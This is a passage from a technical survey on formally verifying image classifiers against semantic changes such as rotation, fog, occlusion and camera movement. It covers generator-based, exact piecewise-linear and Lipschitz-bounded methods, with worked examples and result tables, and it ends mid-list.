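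Nobody has a simple formula for how fog or snow changes a photograph. But if a neural network has learned the change from examples, it is already a set of layers and can take the place of g. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, verify classifiers this way, in work that also forms a chapter of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns from pairs of clean and changed images how to turn one into the other. Its generator G takes the clean image x and a short list of numbers z. The family to verify is

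{ G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }

where two further learned networks, μ and σ, set the centre and the scale for each image. Joining G to the classifier gives a network with z as its input, just as with SP-layers.

The final layer of such generators usually applies a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᵖ), to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. An MNIST generator has 784 of these and a CIFAR-10 generator has 3,072. Many verifiers enclose each sigmoid between two lines once and have no way to improve the lines if the proof fails. Wu and colleagues improve them only where necessary:

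1. Enclose every sigmoid between two straight lines, and try to prove robustness.
2. If this fails, examine the counterexample that the verifier returns. If it uses correct sigmoid values throughout, the failure is real.
3. Otherwise, add a tighter bound with two straight pieces that excludes the incorrect value, and try again.

Suppose a sigmoid's input p ranges from −4 to 4. One suitable line above the curve allows an output of almost 0.6 at p = 0, where the true value is 0.5. If the counterexample uses 0.58 there, the new bound can pass through (0, 0.5), with a slope of 0.12 to the left and 0.25 to the right. It never falls below the sigmoid on this range and rules out 0.58. Adding such bounds for every sigmoid at the start would make the problem much larger, and most of the bounds would not help the proof.

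For sheared MNIST digits, this refinement raised the average certified δ from 0.139 to 0.157 on one pair of networks. Straight lines without any search gave 0.104. The average time rose from 7.8 to 84.1 seconds. With 20 minutes per image, the method certified the following numbers out of 100 correctly classified images.

| Dataset and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
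| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

These values of δ measure distance in the generator's own coordinates, not degrees of rotation or amounts of fog. σ(x) rescales δ for each image, so the same δ can mean a different amount of rotation for two digits. Comparing rows is therefore risky, and the rotation results do not convert directly into the degrees that Semantify-NN certifies.

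Two classifiers trained by different methods had nearly the same accuracy on digits changed by the shear generator, 78.7% and 79.5%, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified 37.0% of the images for the first and 73.8% for the second. A third classifier, trained on images from a learned model of the change, had an accuracy of 96.5%, and the verifier certified 86.6% of the images for it.

The certificate covers the images the generator produces, which may differ from what a camera records. Earlier work shows that, under certain training conditions, the generator can produce a close match for most real changed images. But the certificate does not cover the small remaining distance in pixel space, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may not hold in practice. They suggest inspecting both the generated images and the counterexamples. A counterexample that looks like a foggy car points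 to a fault in the classifier, while an unrecognizable one suggests that the generator needs more training.

*Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) makes the learned family simpler to verify. It reshapes the generator's coordinates so that each change, such as rain, an artistic style or closing the eyes, has its own direction and varies continuously along it. All versions of one image under one change then lie on a single line segment. The paper's tool, GCERT, describes the images of geometric changes about 60% more tightly than earlier methods. It also allows complete verification when the network's layers are piecewise linear, because a verifier can then trace the segment through them exactly. Even complete verification covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not include every way a real face can close its eyes.

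## Exact checks that enumerate linear pieces

Linear relaxation can leave a range undecided even when the classifier is correct everywhere in it. A verifier can avoid this when the image changes piecewise linearly with a single parameter and the classifier is a ReLU network, because the margin then consists of finitely many straight pieces. Each piece is lowest at one of its ends, so the smallest margin on an interval is at a breakpoint, where two pieces meet, or at an end of the interval. Checking the scores at these points therefore determines whether the classifier is correct on the whole interval.

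Suppose that a classifier looks at one pixel, p = 0.5 + b, where the brightness change b ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, and that its margin is

m = 0.3 − 2·ReLU(p − 0.4) + 4·ReLU(p − 0.6)

| b | p | Margin | Margin with 0.45 in place of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The classifier fails for every b from 0.05 to 0.15, although tests at b = −0.3, 0 and 0.3 all give a positive margin. The two ReLUs switch on at p = 0.4 and p = 0.6, so the breakpoints are b = −0.1 and b = 0.1, and the margin at b = 0.1 is −0.1. If the margin's constant term is 0.45 instead of 0.3, the smallest margin at the two breakpoints and two endpoints is 0.05, which proves that the classifier is correct for every b in the range. This takes only four runs because the verifier enumerates linear pieces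 rather than parameter values.

With several classes, the margin also has corners where the strongest wrong class changes, but the verifier does not need to find them. Between two consecutive breakpoints of the network, the correct class's lead over each other class changes linearly, so if all these leads are positive at both breakpoints, they are also positive between them.

### Following a line through the layers

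Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, give an algorithm called ExactLine that finds the breakpoints of a whole network. It starts with the straight line between two inputs and takes it through one layer at a time:

1. A layer of weighted sums turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so the algorithm only has to compute the two ends.
2. At a ReLU layer, the algorithm compares each neuron's input at the two ends. If the input goes from q to r and changes sign, it crosses zero at a fraction −q/(r − q) of the way along.
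3. The algorithm cuts the segment at every crossing, applies the ReLUs to the cut points and takes each part separately through the next layer.

Weighted sums preserve proportions along a segment, so the algorithm can trace each cut back to a position on the original line.

Their worked example is a toy loan network that takes a person's age and income. An applicant aged 20 earns $30,000 and expects to earn $50,000 at 30. Along the line between these two points, the input to the first ReLU, which produces an approval score, goes from −1 to 2, and the input to the second, which produces a premium, goes from 4 to −2. They cross zero one third and two thirds of the way along, at ages 23⅓ and 26⅔, so three linear pieces describe the output at every age from 20 to 30. If another layer applies a ReLU to the score minus the premium, its input goes from −4 to −2 on the first piece, from −2 to 1 on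 the second and from 1 to 2 on the third. It crosses zero once, on the second piece, which adds a breakpoint at about age 25.6.

ExactLine finds the class a network assigns to every point on a straight line between two inputs. For images, that line represents a semantic change only if the change alters every pixel value in proportion to its parameter, as dimming does. ExactLine can also treat the transformation as part of the network. Mohapatra and colleagues built their colour layers from ReLUs, so the combined network is piecewise linear in a single colour parameter. ExactLine could in principle find the exact hue at which each photograph is first misclassified, whereas linear relaxation left a range of hues undecided.

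With l layers of d ReLUs each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to d^l. For six layers of 2,048 ReLUs, that is about 7 × 10¹⁹, but real networks produce far fewer pieces because most ReLUs never switch along a given line. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces along lines from a black image to CIFAR-10 test photographs, which amounts to fading each photograph in from black. Excluding some outliers, three networks averaged about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes had up to five times fewer pieces over the same distance, so this training can also reduce the computation needed for an exact check.

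ExactLine often took only seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. On large ImageNet networks it took over an hour, mostly because of max-pooling layers. These layers keep the largest value in each small window, so they add a breakpoint whenever a different value becomes the largest. The implementation uses floating-point arithmetic, so the computed breakpoints can be slightly misplaced. Sotoudeh and Thakur consider these errors too small to matter in practice, but the result is exact only in real-number arithmetic.

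They also applied the algorithm to ACAS Xu, a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Along a line of head-on approaches at different distances, the algorithm found a range of distances where the network advised a strong left turn, inside a longer range where it advised a weak one. A plot of sampled distances had missed this. They could vary the angle of the other aircraft in the same way, because ACAS Xu receives that angle as an input. An image classifier receives only pixels, whose values do not follow a straight line as the picture rotates.

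### Lines through a generator

A generator can turn a straight line between two of its inputs into a more complicated change in the image. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) use an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network rebuilds the image from them. They encode a photograph of a face and its mirror image, and join the two codes by a straight line. The decoder maps the points on this line to pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. If the decoder uses ReLUs, these pictures form a chain of straight segments in pixel space, and an exact method can follow the chain through the classifier.

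Decoders produce so many segments that the exact method often ran out of memory. ApproxLine, the tool in this paper, therefore replaces runs of short neighbouring segments with boxes, which give each neuron a range of values. It passes the boxes through the remaining layers using interval bound propagation and follows the other segments exactly. The method remains sound because each box contains the segments it replaces.

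ApproxLine also tracks how much of the original line each segment or box represents. In one small example, a ReLU layer cuts a chain of four segments into six. The tool replaces five of these segments, which represent 60% of the line, with a single box. At the output, every point in the box is classified correctly, but the remaining segment contains a failure. The classifier is therefore correct on at least 60% of the line. This lower bound is guaranteed, unlike an estimate from random samples. Measuring how much of the remaining segment is classified correctly would give the exact fraction.

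Mirman and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, using a decoder with 74,128 neurons and a detector with 24,676 neurons that recognises 40 attributes, such as baldness. For 100 pairs of photographs, the upper and lower limits on the share of the line with correct attributes differed by less than 0.002 on average and took less than 30 seconds to compute. Two verifiers that use convex enclosures proved nothing on a similar task with MNIST digits. This failure agrees with Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem about mixtures, because any convex set that contains a head facing left and a head facing right also contains their double exposure.

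For one face, the tool proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same throughout the turn. It proved this for 30 attributes when the line added a moustache instead. The detector's answer for "no beard" stayed the same on between 83.522% and 83.528% of that line.

These certificates cover the images that the decoder produces along one line, and those images may show more than the intended change. Yuan and colleagues point out that a face may change gender between two orientations, and that a line between an image and its copy rotated by 30° may pass through one rotated by 90°. GCERT, their tool for certifying changes along single directions of a generator's code, is designed to prevent this. It finds the directions by measuring how small movements of the code alter the image, discarding movements with hardly any effect and splitting the rest into perpendicular directions. It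 then retrains the generator so that equal steps along a direction change the image by similar amounts, without sudden jumps.

GCERT can then use an exact method such as ExactLine on the generator and classifier together. Yuan and colleagues estimate that the complexity of complete verification is on the order of (2^N)^L for a region of inputs, where N is the width of the network and L its number of layers, but only (N²)^L for a segment. With 100 neurons in each of three layers, these are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ and 10¹². The exact method also finds parts of the segment past the first failure where the classifier is correct again, so it can compute the share of the segment that is safe.

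They require the segment for a 30° rotation to produce every rotated version of the image up to 30° and no other pictures. A ReLU generator generally cannot do this exactly, because its pictures form a chain of straight segments, whereas images rotated with bilinear interpolation follow a curve in pixel space. How closely the generator's pictures match real rotations must therefore be measured. The tool also does not certify changes that were missing from the generator's training data.

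### Exact intervals for changes described in words

The vision-language certificates of Yang and colleagues are exact too, but their pieces are curved. They move an image's point on the sphere along an arc through an angle φ, from one description towards another. The image's class is the one whose description is closest, so for any two classes, the lead of one over the other is

A·cos φ + B·sin φ + C

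where A, B and C depend on the image and the descriptions. Unless it is zero everywhere, this expression is zero at no more than two angles per turn, and a formula gives both. The method calculates these angles for every pair of classes, sorts them and checks the class once between each pair of neighbours. With 101 kinds of food there are 5,050 pairs of classes, and so at most 10,100 angles to calculate.

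For example, if A = 0.03, B = −0.04 and C = 0.02, the lead is 0.05 at φ = 0° and falls to zero at about 60.4°. If there are no other classes, the certificate covers every angle from 0° up to that angle.

The point for a real photograph of the changed object may not lie exactly on the arc, so Yang and colleagues also calculate which angles remain safe if it lies within a distance d of the arc. The lead must then exceed d times the distance between the two class descriptions. If d is 0.05 and the descriptions are 0.5 apart, the lead must exceed 0.025, which shortens the certified range in the example from 60.4° to about 31.1°. The user has to choose d, because Yang and colleagues do not estimate how far real photographs lie from the arc.

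To test whether the arcs follow real changes, they built image sequences that show a gradual change and fitted a reference arc to each. They then measured the share of the range over which the prediction stayed the same and compared it with the share on the reference arc. For artificially generated changes in flower shape, the shares differed by 8.7 percentage points on average when the text set the end of the range, and by 19.3 points for a straight line analysed with ExactLine. With real photographs, the arcs were usually closer to the reference than the straight lines were, but for background changes in aircraft pictures, the difference was 14.9 points for the text-based arc and 13.0 for the straight line.

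This test is not fully independent, because the same vision-language model helped order the real photographs. It also evaluates how well each path represents the change, not the calculation of where the class changes along it. The certificate from that calculation is exact on the arc, but it covers points on the sphere, not images. Yang and colleagues warn against reading it as a guarantee for safety-critical use.

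### Occlusion as extra layers

A patch that can slide to any position has two continuous parameters, so the range to check is a rectangle and the linear pieces are polygons instead of intervals. Guo and colleagues write the patch as extra layers in front of the classifier, much like SP-layers. For a patch of height h whose top row is at position a, the first two layers calculate how far it covers image row i:

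ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i + 1 − a − h))

If h = 3 and a = 4.5, this gives 0.5 for row 4, 1 for rows 5 and 6, 0.5 for row 7 and 0 for all other rows. The same formula gives the cover for each column. A third layer combines the two for each pixel as ReLU(row cover + column cover − 1), and a fourth moves the pixel that fraction of the way towards the patch's colour. The third layer adds the covers rather than multiplying them because a product of two variables is not piecewise linear.

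OccRob passes the combined network to Marabou, which uses satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver looks for numbers that satisfy a set of arithmetic conditions joined by "and" and "or". Here the conditions describe the network and require a patch position at which the classifier picks a wrong class. Once each ReLU is fixed as off or on, only linear conditions remain. The solver works through the off/on combinations and discards whole groups that have no solution. Any position it finds is a counterexample. If no combination has a solution, the classifier is robust for every real-valued position. In principle this makes the method sound and complete.

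Guo and colleagues speed up the search by dividing the range of positions into smaller rectangles, which separate processors can check at the same time, and by testing the most likely wrong classes first, so that the search can stop early if there is a failure. In their experiments, dividing the range made verification up to 8 times faster for robust images and up to 24 times faster for the others. Sorting the classes made it up to 5 times faster when there was a failure.

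The table compares OccRob with a direct encoding, which describes the patch and the network to a general SMT solver without the extra layers. Guo and colleagues gave the direct encoding similar speed-ups, including parallel processing and a form of range splitting, because without them it timed out on almost every task, even with the smallest network. The times are averages in seconds for a 2-by-2-pixel patch of one fixed colour.

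| Network | MNIST, OccRob | MNIST, direct | Traffic signs, OccRob | Traffic signs, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 49.6 | 165.5 | 21.0 | 340.9 |
| Medium | 98.6 | 833.0 | 42.2 | 680.8 |
| Large | 199.2 | timed out | 103.4 | timed out |

All these networks are small, with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs. If the patch could sit only at whole-pixel positions, checking an MNIST digit would take 27 × 27 = 729 runs, or less than a tenth of a second at 10,000 images a second. Allowing positions between pixels therefore makes the check more than a thousand times slower on the medium network.

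The tool also handles multiform patches, in which each covered pixel can change separately. With 5 by 5 patches, it found failures for 9 of 21 traffic signs when pixels could change by up to 0.05, and for 19 when the limit was 0.40. On MNIST, up to 7.3% of the separate searches reached their 60-second limit. A search that times out leaves part of the range undecided, so an image is proved robust only if all its searches finish.

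The results for multiform patches between pixels need more caution because the implementation differs from the paper's definition. The paper defines a pixel's change as its cover times the chosen colour change, which is again a product of two variables that Marabou cannot handle. The implementation instead uses ReLU(cover + colour change − 1) for increases, and the same formula with the sign reversed for decreases. With a cover of 0.5 and a colour change of 0.1, the pixel changes by 0.05 under the definition but stays the same in the implementation. The implemented changes are never larger than the defined ones, so a verdict of "robust" can fail to cover some of the images that the definition allows.

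### Why sliding patches may be hard to verify

Guo and colleagues state that verifying a ReLU network against occlusion is NP-complete, even for patches of one colour. The proof, in the appendix, fixes the patch's width, height and colour, and lets only its two coordinates vary, each over a range of real values. Such a patch has at most one whole-pixel position for each pixel of the image, and checking one position takes one run of the network, so if the problem is hard, the difficulty must come from the positions between pixels.

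However, the proof does not establish that verification against occlusion is hard. Its argument is that the problem is a special case of deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given set of outputs from a given set of inputs. That general problem is NP-complete, but a special case of a hard problem can be easy. For example, checking a network on a single image is also a special case, and it takes one run of the network. To prove hardness, one would have to show how to turn every case of some known hard problem into an occlusion problem.

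The claim may still be true for deep networks, because a single real number can hold many yes-or-no choices in its binary digits, and a network with enough layers can read them out one by one. But with a fixed number of layers, the number of pieces grows only polynomially with the width. In a plane, n straight lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, so each layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most roughly the square of its width. Hardness would therefore need both real-valued positions and networks of unlimited depth.

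### How the number of pieces grows

Even with one parameter, the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. The layer 2·ReLU(z) − 4·ReLU(z − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as z goes from 0 to 1. Applying it to its own output gives two peaks, and each further layer doubles the number of peaks. After 30 layers, which use only 60 ReLUs, there are 2³⁰ pieces, more than a billion.

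Adding parameters increases the number of linear pieces even in a single layer. The table shows the maximum for one layer of 600 ReLUs.

| Parameters | Most pieces |
|---|---|
| 1 | 601 |
| 2 | 180,301 |
| 3 | about 36 million |
| 10 | about 1.6 × 10²¹ |

With 600 or more parameters, the limit on the number of linear pieces reaches 2⁶⁰⁰, because every on/off combination of the 600 ReLUs can then occur. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid most of this growth by restricting the input to a line. When there are several continuous parameters, a line covers only one way of varying them together.

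Rotation causes a different problem, because its pieces are curved even with one parameter. Suppose a 3 by 3 image is black except for a white pixel in the bottom right corner, and we rotate it anticlockwise by θ with bilinear interpolation. From 0° to 90°, the middle pixel on the right side takes its value from the same four pixels, and that value is cos θ · sin θ. It is 0 at both ends and 0.5 at 45°. If the classifier's margin is 0.4 minus this value, the margin is 0.4 at 0° and 90° but −0.1 at 45°. There is no breakpoint in between, so checking only the breakpoints and ends would wrongly pass the classifier.

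In principle, an exact check could follow the curves instead. As long as no ReLU switches and each pixel keeps the same four sources, the correct class's lead over any other class is a constant plus multiples of the sines and cosines of θ and 2θ. Unless this expression is zero everywhere, it has at most four zeros per full turn, and a program could compute them. ExactLine, ApproxLine and OccRob do not do this because they all rely on straight pieces.

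## Bounding rotated and otherwise warped images

A verifier can enclose the curves that rotation produces instead of following them. Linear relaxation bounds a ReLU with straight lines, and such lines can also bound a pixel's value as a function of the angle. DeepG (2019) and its successors fit these lines to every pixel of the warped image and pass them to a network verifier.

### The path of one pixel

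Take a 5 by 5 image that is black except for one white pixel, two places to the right of the centre and one place down. Rotate it anticlockwise by θ with bilinear interpolation, and watch the output pixel two places to the right of the centre. Software reads its value from the point (2cos θ, −2 sin θ) of the original image. As θ grows, this point moves along an arc, and the pixel's value is

- (2cos θ − 1)·2 sin θ from 0° to 30°
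- (2cos θ − 1)·(2 − 2 sin θ) from 30° to 60°
- 0 from 60° to 90°

The formula changes at 30° and 60° because the arc crosses a line of the pixel grid there, and interpolation switches to a different set of four neighbours. The value is continuous at each crossing, but its slope changes abruptly. At 30°, the value goes from rising by about 0.005 per degree to falling by about 0.040 per degree.

Pixels further from the centre have more complicated curves. At the edge of an MNIST image, 14 pixels out, the arc for a 30° turn is more than 7 pixels long and can cross eight or more grid lines. Each crossing may add a kink to the curve.

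Semantify-NN, which needed thousands of small intervals for rotation, bounds each operation in the formula separately, which loses precision. Between 24° and 36°, the first factor of the example ranges from 0.62 to 0.83 and the second from 0.81 to 1, so multiplying the two ranges gives a range of 0.50 to 0.83 for the pixel. But the pixel never exceeds 0.73, because the two factors peak at different angles.

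### Fitting and shifting the lines

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this loss by treating the whole path from angle to pixel value as one function. For each pixel, DeepG works as follows:

1. Rotate the image by several sampled angles and record the pixel's value at each.
2. Find the straight line that stays at or below all the samples with the smallest average gap, and the matching line above them.
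3. Prove a Lipschitz constant for the gap between the pixel's value and each line.
4. Use this constant to calculate how far the curve could cross each line between samples, and move the line outwards by that much.

For the example pixel, we can sample the range from 24° to 36° at four angles. The best lower line passes through the samples at 24° and 36°, and the best upper line through those at 28° and 32°.

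| Angle | Lower line | Pixel value | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24° | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.784 |
| 28° | 0.618 | 0.719 | 0.719 |
| 30° (not sampled) | 0.591 | 0.732 | 0.687 |
| 32° | 0.564 | 0.654 | 0.654 |
| 36° | 0.510 | 0.510 | 0.590 |

The upper line fits all four samples but is 0.045 too low at 30°. A verifier that used it would exclude the pixel's true value there and could approve a classifier that fails at that angle. More samples would reduce the error but could not rule it out, for the same reason that a grid of tests cannot verify a range.

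The third step bounds how fast the gap between the value and the upper line can change between samples. Brightness in this picture changes by at most 1 per pixel, horizontally or vertically. Between 24° and 36°, the point from which software reads the value moves at most 0.021 pixels per degree horizontally and 0.032 vertically, so the value changes by at most 0.053 per degree. The upper line falls by 0.016 per degree, so the gap changes by less than 0.07 per degree.

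A program can now divide the range into equal parts, measure the gap at the centre of each part, and add 0.07 for each degree between the centre and either end. It must then raise the upper line by the largest result.

| Number of parts | Width of each part | Upper line moves up by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12° | 0.465 |
| 12 | 1° | 0.070 |
| 120 | 0.1° | 0.048 |

All three shifts are sound, and the last is close to the required 0.045. With 120 parts, the program also shifts the lower line down by about 0.0025. That line was already valid everywhere, but the program cannot establish this from the centres alone.

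To save computation, DeepG starts with a few parts of the parameter range and repeatedly splits the one that could contain the largest violation, until its estimate of that violation is within a chosen error of the true value. Smoothing methods and searches such as GeoRobust also rely on Lipschitz constants, but DeepG needs one only for the image, which is much easier to bound than the Lipschitz constant of the network's margin.

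The network verifier receives two lines per pixel, all functions of the same angle, so it keeps some of the information about how pixels change together. Balunovic and colleagues describe their lines as asymptotically optimal, meaning that the lines approach the best possible ones as the program samples more angles and reduces the error.

Even the best lines leave a gap around a curve, and narrower intervals shrink that gap. Cohen and colleagues reran DeepG on a four-layer MNIST network with about 9,600 ReLUs, trained to resist small changes to pixels. For rotations of up to 30° either way, DeepG certified 86 of 100 digits with intervals of 6° and 98 with intervals of 1°. The narrower intervals raised the time per digit from 48 to 211 seconds. For a CIFAR-10 network with about 45,000 ReLUs, DeepG took 40 minutes per photograph for rotations of up to 10°. These runs used an older processor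 than the original experiments and took longer.

### Two pieces instead of one line

Two lines can follow a kink in a pixel's value that a single line cannot. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) divide the parameter range in two and fit a line to each half, while requiring both lines to bound the sampled values over the whole range. For the upper bound, the pixel's value must stay below both lines, which form a roof.

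For the example pixel, one line passes through the samples at 24° and 28° and the other through those at 32° and 36°. Together they form an upper bound that has to be raised by only 0.005 to cover the true curve, compared with 0.045 for a single line. A second line would not improve the lower bound here, because the curve bulges upwards and the line between its ends is already the best fit. The method suits curves with one sharp corner, but on a curve with many ups and downs, the two lines have nearly the same slope.

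Batten and colleagues pass these bounds to VENUS, a complete verifier that uses mixed-integer linear programming. VENUS represents each ReLU's on/off state with a 0-or-1 variable. The table shows the share of 50 MNIST digits that VENUS verified for a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters. Each range had one parameter and was checked as a whole, with a limit of 30 minutes per digit.

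| Change, with the paper's range setting | Single lines | Two pieces | Average time with two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,044 s |
| Shear, 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,044 s |
| Scaling, 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,663 s |
| Translation, 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,397 s |

The paper's largest reported gain, 32% more cases verified, is a difference in percentage points and equals 16 images of digits. The gain was at most 6 points on a fully connected network with two layers of 256 ReLUs. On a network with six such layers, VENUS verified almost nothing with either kind of bound.

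The two-layer results also show a limit of using a complete verifier. VENUS determines exactly whether the network classifies everything in the enclosing set correctly, but that set includes images no shear produces. With single-line bounds, VENUS verified 20% of the digits against shear and reported counterexamples for the other 80%. With two-piece bounds, it verified 26%. If both runs used the same digits, the first run's counterexamples for three of them were images no shear produces.

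Batten and colleagues compared their results with DeepG's published results for rotations of up to 30°, divided into ten intervals. DeepG had certified 87.8% of MNIST digits. Replacing its network verifier with VENUS raised this to 90.8%, and adding the second piece raised it to 92.9%, at 28.3 seconds per digit. For CIFAR-10 photographs rotated by up to 2° and sheared by up to 2% at once, the three figures were 54.2%, 65.0% and 66.0%, and the last took 204.9 seconds per photograph. On these narrow ranges, most of the improvement came from the better network verifier, because a short stretch of curve is nearly straight and a second piece helps less.

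### Super-DeepG's formulas for graphics processors

Super-DeepG, by Cohen and colleagues, returns to single lines and computes them fast enough to use on many narrow intervals. DeepG fits each pixel's lines with an optimisation solver and then splits the range step by step, an approach poorly suited to graphics processors. Super-DeepG replaces both procedures.

With one parameter, some best line always touches two of the samples. Super-DeepG therefore fits a line by trying the one through every pair, discarding those that cross to the wrong side of another sample, and keeping the closest of the rest. The four samples in the worked example give only six pairs. To find the shift, Super-DeepG divides the range into equal parts from the start, as in the table of 1, 12 and 120 parts, and evaluates them all at once for every pixel.

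The table compares the two programs at matching precision, on networks with the same designs as those in the DeepG reruns. Each row covers 100 images.

| Images and change | Range | Certified by DeepG / Super-DeepG | DeepG, per image | Super-DeepG, per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation | 30° either way | 98 / 98 | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation | 10° either way | 65 / 65 | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
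| CIFAR-10, scaling | 1% either way | 69 / 75 | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |
| CIFAR-10, shear | 2% either way | 69 / 69 | 278.29 s | 0.71 s |
| MNIST, translation | 1 pixel each way, on both axes | 98 / 98 | 460.93 s | 1.34 s |

The reported speed-up of 526 times comes from the top row. For scaling and shearing MNIST digits, the speed-up was about 27 times. DeepG ran on a 20-core processor and Super-DeepG on a graphics processor, so the ratios reflect both better formulas and more powerful hardware. The gain is just as useful, since the new formulas allow the program to use such hardware well.

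Super-DeepG is fast enough to use narrower intervals, which make its bounds more precise. With intervals of 6°, it certified 86 rotated digits, compared with 91 for the two-piece method. With intervals of 1°, it certified 98, in a small fraction of the time the two-piece method took. Sampling ten angles per interval was enough, and sampling more did not significantly improve the results.

Cohen and colleagues also tested Super-DeepG on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using a ready-made network from the 2024 verification competition that had not been trained to withstand rotation. The network classified 59 of 100 images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 18 of those for rotations of up to 5° either way. It split this range into 500 intervals of 0.02° and took 3.73 seconds per image. FGV, an earlier verifier for graphics processors that encloses each operation in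 simple ranges, ran out of memory on the same task as its intervals became narrower.

FGV does better on networks trained specifically for it. On one such MNIST network, it certified as many rotated digits as Super-DeepG and took 0.002 seconds per digit instead of 0.17. But a seven-layer TinyImageNet network trained this way classified only 26% of unrotated images correctly.

### Moving the camera

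Rotating a flat picture is the same as rolling the camera about the direction it points. Turning the camera to one side also changes the perspective, which stretches some parts of the picture more than others. For a flat object such as a traffic sign, a homography describes the change from one view to another. Each new coordinate is one weighted sum of the old coordinates divided by another, and the divisor accounts for depth.

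Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive these formulas for three rotations and three movements of the camera. If the camera yaws (turns sideways) by ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance a from the centre takes its value from the horizontal position

f·(f·sin ψ + a·cos ψ) / (f·cos ψ − a·sin ψ)

where f is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. Suppose f is 50 and ψ is 5°. A pixel 10 places to the right of the centre reads from position 14.6, a distance of 4.6 pixels, while one 10 places to the left reads from −5.5, a distance of 4.5. The vertical position also changes, by an amount that depends on the column.

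The divisor reaches zero at a critical angle, 78.7° for the pixel on the right. No Lipschitz constant exists for a range that includes this angle. In the experiments, the critical angles were all at least 72°, far outside the tested ranges. Within those ranges, Durand and colleagues find where the position changes fastest and calculate the Lipschitz constant from this. They then fit and shift piecewise lines as Batten and colleagues do, using two pieces above each pixel's curve and two below, and process pixels in parallel. For 5° flat rotations of MNIST digits, this reduced the time to compute the bounds from 87.6 to 7.0 seconds.

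They tested networks from the annual verification competition on 100 images from each dataset. The MNIST network has two layers of 256 ReLUs, the CIFAR-10 network is a small convolutional one, and the traffic-sign network takes 30-by-30-pixel images and has two quantised convolutional layers. In each row of the upper part of the table, a single parameter varies over one interval, from zero to the value shown.

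| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs (GTSRB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, 5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (tilting up or down), 5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw, 5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Forward movement, 1 m | 50% | 21% | 0% |
| Sideways movement, 1 m | 73% | 83% | 0% |
| Vertical movement, 1 m | 53% | 24% | 0% |
| Average time to compute the bounds | 42.0 s | 1,858.6 s | 292.6 s |
| Average verification time | 8.23 s | 41.33 s | 5,323.8 s |
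| Timeouts, all rows together | 0 | 2 | 178 |

VENUS certified no traffic sign for any camera movement, although verification took almost an hour and a half on average. Durand and colleagues attribute this result to the networks' fragility, which earlier competitions had found with simple pixel changes. That is plausible, but 178 of the 600 checks ended without a verdict, and a counterexample from the enclosing set may not be a view that any camera position produces. The results therefore do not show that every sign has a real failure.

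Wider ranges loosen the bounds and give the network more chances to fail. For yaw on MNIST, VENUS certified 76% of digits up to 1°, 57% up to 3°, 25% up to 5° and none up to 10°. Durand and colleagues did not split these ranges, though they name splitting as the usual remedy. With a range of 5°, the certified share also fell as networks got deeper, from 25% with two layers to 15% with four and 7% with six.

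The certificates also depend on what fills the parts of the picture outside the original photograph. A real camera would see more of the scene there, but the main experiments fill them with black. For yaw of up to 2.5° on CIFAR-10, VENUS certified 34% of images with black filling and 42% when the picture was reflected at its edge. The formulas for sideways, forward and vertical movement also assume that the scene is flat and that nothing blocks the view.

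The last experiment used a small network that decides whether a runway is visible in a 32×32-pixel image. The method certified 16% of test images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. Both ranges are tiny for an aircraft on approach, so the result provides far less assurance than landing systems would need.

In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected their program by adding a term missing from the Lipschitz constant, the slope of the fitted line. In the worked example, this slope is 0.016 per degree, which raises the limit from 0.053 to almost 0.07. Without it, the calculated shift can be too small and the resulting proof unsound, however many angles the program samples.

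### Pictures with several moving parts

A homography moves the whole picture at once, but objects in a scene often move separately. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) studies networks that control a machine using pictures of it. One of the test machines, Acrobot, has two linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point and carries the second, which rotates about the end of the first.

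They give each arm its own image and a mask, which records how much of each pixel the arm covers. If two black arms cover fractions α₁ and α₂ of a pixel on a white background, the pixel's value is

(1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂)

The verification then has four steps:

1. DeepG computes lines for the colours and mask of each arm over the allowed angles.
2. CROWN, a linear relaxation method, encloses the products that combine the arms into one picture.
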